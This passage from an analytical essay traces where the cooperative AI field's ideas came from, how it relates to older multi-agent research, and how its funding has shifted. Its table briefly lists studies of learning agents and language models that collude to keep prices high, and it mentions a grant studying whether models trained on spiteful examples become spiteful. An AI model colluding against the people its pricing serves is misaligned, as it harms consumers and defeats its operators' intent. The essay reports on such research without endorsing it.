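Together these two grants come to a little over $100,000, about 3% of the money in the 17 published grants. That is very little for political science, since Clifton's agenda took its account of war from Fearon and Robert Powell. Ideas have moved easily from political science to AI, but far fewer seem to have gone the other way. A conflict scholar who had taken up the problem might ask, for example, how the likelihood of preventive war changes when the rising state can bind itself with software. That question would be a natural extension of Fearon's model, and it matters more to governments than most of the games in this literature.

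### Results the agenda prompted, and results it adopted

The table below lists the main results on bargaining, commitment, institutions, collusion and language-model agents. It records shared authors and grants as links to a cooperative AI agenda, because these are better evidence of influence than a citation made out of courtesy. "Came first" means the work predates all the 2020 agendas.

| Result | Date | Authors' fields | Link to an agenda | Older line of work? |
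|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining explanations of war | 1995 | Political science | Came first | Yes |
| Programs that cooperate with their copies | 1984–2004 | Economics, computer science | Came first | Yes |
| Folk theorem for commitment devices | 2010 | Economics, computer science | Came first | Yes |
| FairBot | 2014 | Mathematics, AI safety | Came first | Yes |
| Simulation-based programs for two players | 2018 | Computer science | Came first | Yes |
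| Q-learning sellers that keep prices high | 2019 draft | Economics | Came first | Yes |
| Normative disagreement | 2021 | Machine learning, political science | Clifton and Dafoe are co-authors | Partly |
| Safe Pareto improvements | 2022 | Computer science | Same authors as the 2023 agenda | Partly |
| Contracts between learning agents | 2022 | Computer science | A co-author later received a foundation grant | Yes |
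| Conditional disclosure | 2023 | AI safety | Clifton is a co-author | Yes |
| Paying to simulate another player | 2023 | Computer science | Shares authors with the 2023 agenda | Partly |
| Cooperation based on similarity | 2023 | Computer science | Shares authors with the 2023 agenda | Yes |
| Auctions for a language model's words | 2023 | Computer science | No shared authors | Yes |
| Fishing villages of language models | 2024 | Computer science | A foundation grant covers further work | Yes |
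| Language models that keep prices high | 2024 | Economics, computer science | Cites neither the 2020 agenda nor the 2025 report | Yes |
| Comparison of rules for language models | 2026 | Computer science | First author trained at FOCAL | Yes |

Cooperative AI plainly adopted the first six results rather than prompting them, and on this evidence it can't be credited with the auctions or the language-model sellers. The other eight have some link to an agenda or its funding, but that doesn't show that the agenda caused the work. Oesterheld published on program equilibrium in 2018 and would presumably have gone on to study simulation and similarity as part of some other research program. Economists had known for decades that a suitable payment can change a game, and a machine-learning researcher could have tried this with learning agents without reading an agenda.

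The paper on normative disagreement is the strongest candidate for a result that the agenda prompted. Stastny and colleagues presented it at the 2021 workshop and put "cooperative AI" in its title, and two of its co-authors had each written an agenda the year before. Researchers would have had little reason to run its experiments unless they were interested in whether separately trained agents could cooperate.

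Safe Pareto improvements are the next best candidate, because few people outside this circle seem to have worked on them. But they grew out of an older worry about extortion and Baumann's surrogate goals, which Clifton's agenda discussed in January 2020. Dafoe and colleagues' paper came out at the end of that year, so if an agenda deserves credit for them, Clifton's has the better claim.

FairBot shows that AI safety researchers were using game theory, and adding to it, years before anyone proposed cooperative AI as a field. After 2020, more people worked on a wider range of problems, including contracts and institutions as well as programs that reason about one another.

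### Old work under a new name

Researchers who study multi-agent systems (MAS) have complained that newcomers ignore their work. *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns that the rapid growth of language-model agents could lead people to misunderstand or abandon decades of established principles. The 2025 survey quotes other researchers who fear that effort will go into "revisiting problems the MAS literature has already addressed". The full title of *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) ends with the question "Are We Reinventing the Wheel?"

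*Nexus* (2025), which presents a software framework for language-model agents, acknowledges that recent work on such agents has developed largely in parallel with traditional multi-agent research, or even independently of it. Engineers mostly wanted a practical way to connect several language models, and they didn't start from the older theory.

These complaints are about the boom in language-model agents as a whole, but a critic could easily extend them to cooperative AI. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued that AI researchers should study agents with mixed motives as well as agents with a common goal, and should work with other disciplines. She divided the subject by how far the agents' interests agree, how many agents there are, whether they are people or machines, and whether anyone can build institutions for them. Much of the 2020 agenda's structure therefore dates back to at least 1997.

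In their review of earlier work, Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus and note that her divisions will recur in their own paper. They also cover decades of research on auctions, negotiation, disaster response and artificial societies. Kraus helped to organise the first workshop and gave a talk there, and two other veterans of multi-agent research, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Wooldridge, sat on its panel. Wooldridge co-wrote a 1995 paper that *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* lists as a classic definition of an intelligent agent. Even if cooperative AI is an attempt to rename these researchers' work, they seem to have taken part willingly.

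Dafoe and colleagues also explain why they thought the old subject needed renewed attention. A 2005 survey of how groups of agents learn to cooperate was mostly limited to agents with a common goal, so researchers had only partly followed Kraus's advice about mixed motives. They had long known that open systems full of different agents would need agents that learn, and machine learning had improved greatly by 2020. Dafoe and colleagues want cooperative AI to be more than "an umbrella term". They compare it to biology, which we don't regard as merely applied chemistry even though living things are made of chemicals.

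That comparison would be more convincing if the field had clear boundaries. Dafoe and colleagues themselves warned that "cooperative AI" could become vague unless researchers gave it a precise scope. They defined it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, which excludes very little. The 2021 workshop included a paper on optimising mobile phone networks and another on assigning reviewers to academic papers. Both may be good research, but researchers hardly needed a new field to do it.

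A better defence is that AI agents differ from the players in most of game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld built their 2023 agenda on this idea, and being able to copy an agent, simulate it or read its code raises questions that seldom come up with people. Even here, economists and computer scientists came first, writing decades ago about programs that read one another's code. Almost nobody could apply their theorems then, but researchers can now test language models on them.

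So the charge is largely right about where the ideas came from, but unfair if it means that the 2020 agenda hid their origins. The foundation is less careful in its publicity, where *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* describes two papers he co-wrote as having "launched cooperative AI as a field". The papers did launch the name, and a foundation and a lab soon followed, but researchers had long studied the subject.

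### A small number of funders

Until recently, most of the field's dedicated money came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which provided the foundation's $15 million and most of FOCAL's initial funding. The center has since renamed itself Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Clifton wrote one of the 2020 agendas at the Center on Long-Term Risk and was the foundation's interim director when it started, according to *Speakers* (2021), from the conference Absolutely Interdisciplinary. He later became a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the foundation.

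This probably affected which problems people studied. Threats, spite and irreversible commitments are central to Clifton's agenda, and they get more attention in cooperative AI than they would if the main funder were, say, a transport ministry. In 2025 the foundation gave the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 to investigate whether examples of spite in a model's training data make the model more likely to become spiteful during later training. Few other funders would have thought to pay for this. The problem could be neglected or unimportant, and it is hard to tell which when a field has a single main donor.

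The same few people also tend to advise the foundation, apply for its grants and write the field's papers. Three of the foundation's seven listed advisers, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have received its grants. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and is no sign of wrongdoing, but it means that sceptics have had little say in what counts as progress in the field.

The grants, however, seem too varied to reflect only one donor's priorities. They funded research on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another, on how large groups of learning agents come to cooperate, and on software to support negotiators in humanitarian crises, although the foundation could have spent all the money on research into threats. Researchers also adapt proposals to the available funding, so some recipients may have been doing work they had planned to do anyway.

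The sources of money are now changing. In a job advertisement from early 2026, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation said it wanted a "diversified funding base" and that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to evolve. That June it announced a fund with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The fund is worth up to $10 million, or two-thirds as much as the foundation's original endowment.

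The new fund has four priorities: realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor agents and limit the harm they do. Of the agenda's game-theoretic problems, only commitment appears by name, although a proposal for a simulated marketplace could include bargaining. A company that sells AI agents has an obvious interest in all four priorities, but less reason to care why two states with well-aligned systems might still fight. Its customers will be reluctant to let agents trade with strangers if nobody can identify or monitor them.

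With the new partners, the field depends less on one donor's worries, but it may depend more on what AI companies find useful. CAIF's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, was due to start in October 2026. She comes from the UK AI Security Institute and studied public policy and business (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). If researchers choose topics that attract funding, the next few years should bring more test markets and monitoring tools, and game theorists interested in bargaining between states may have to look for funding elsewhere.
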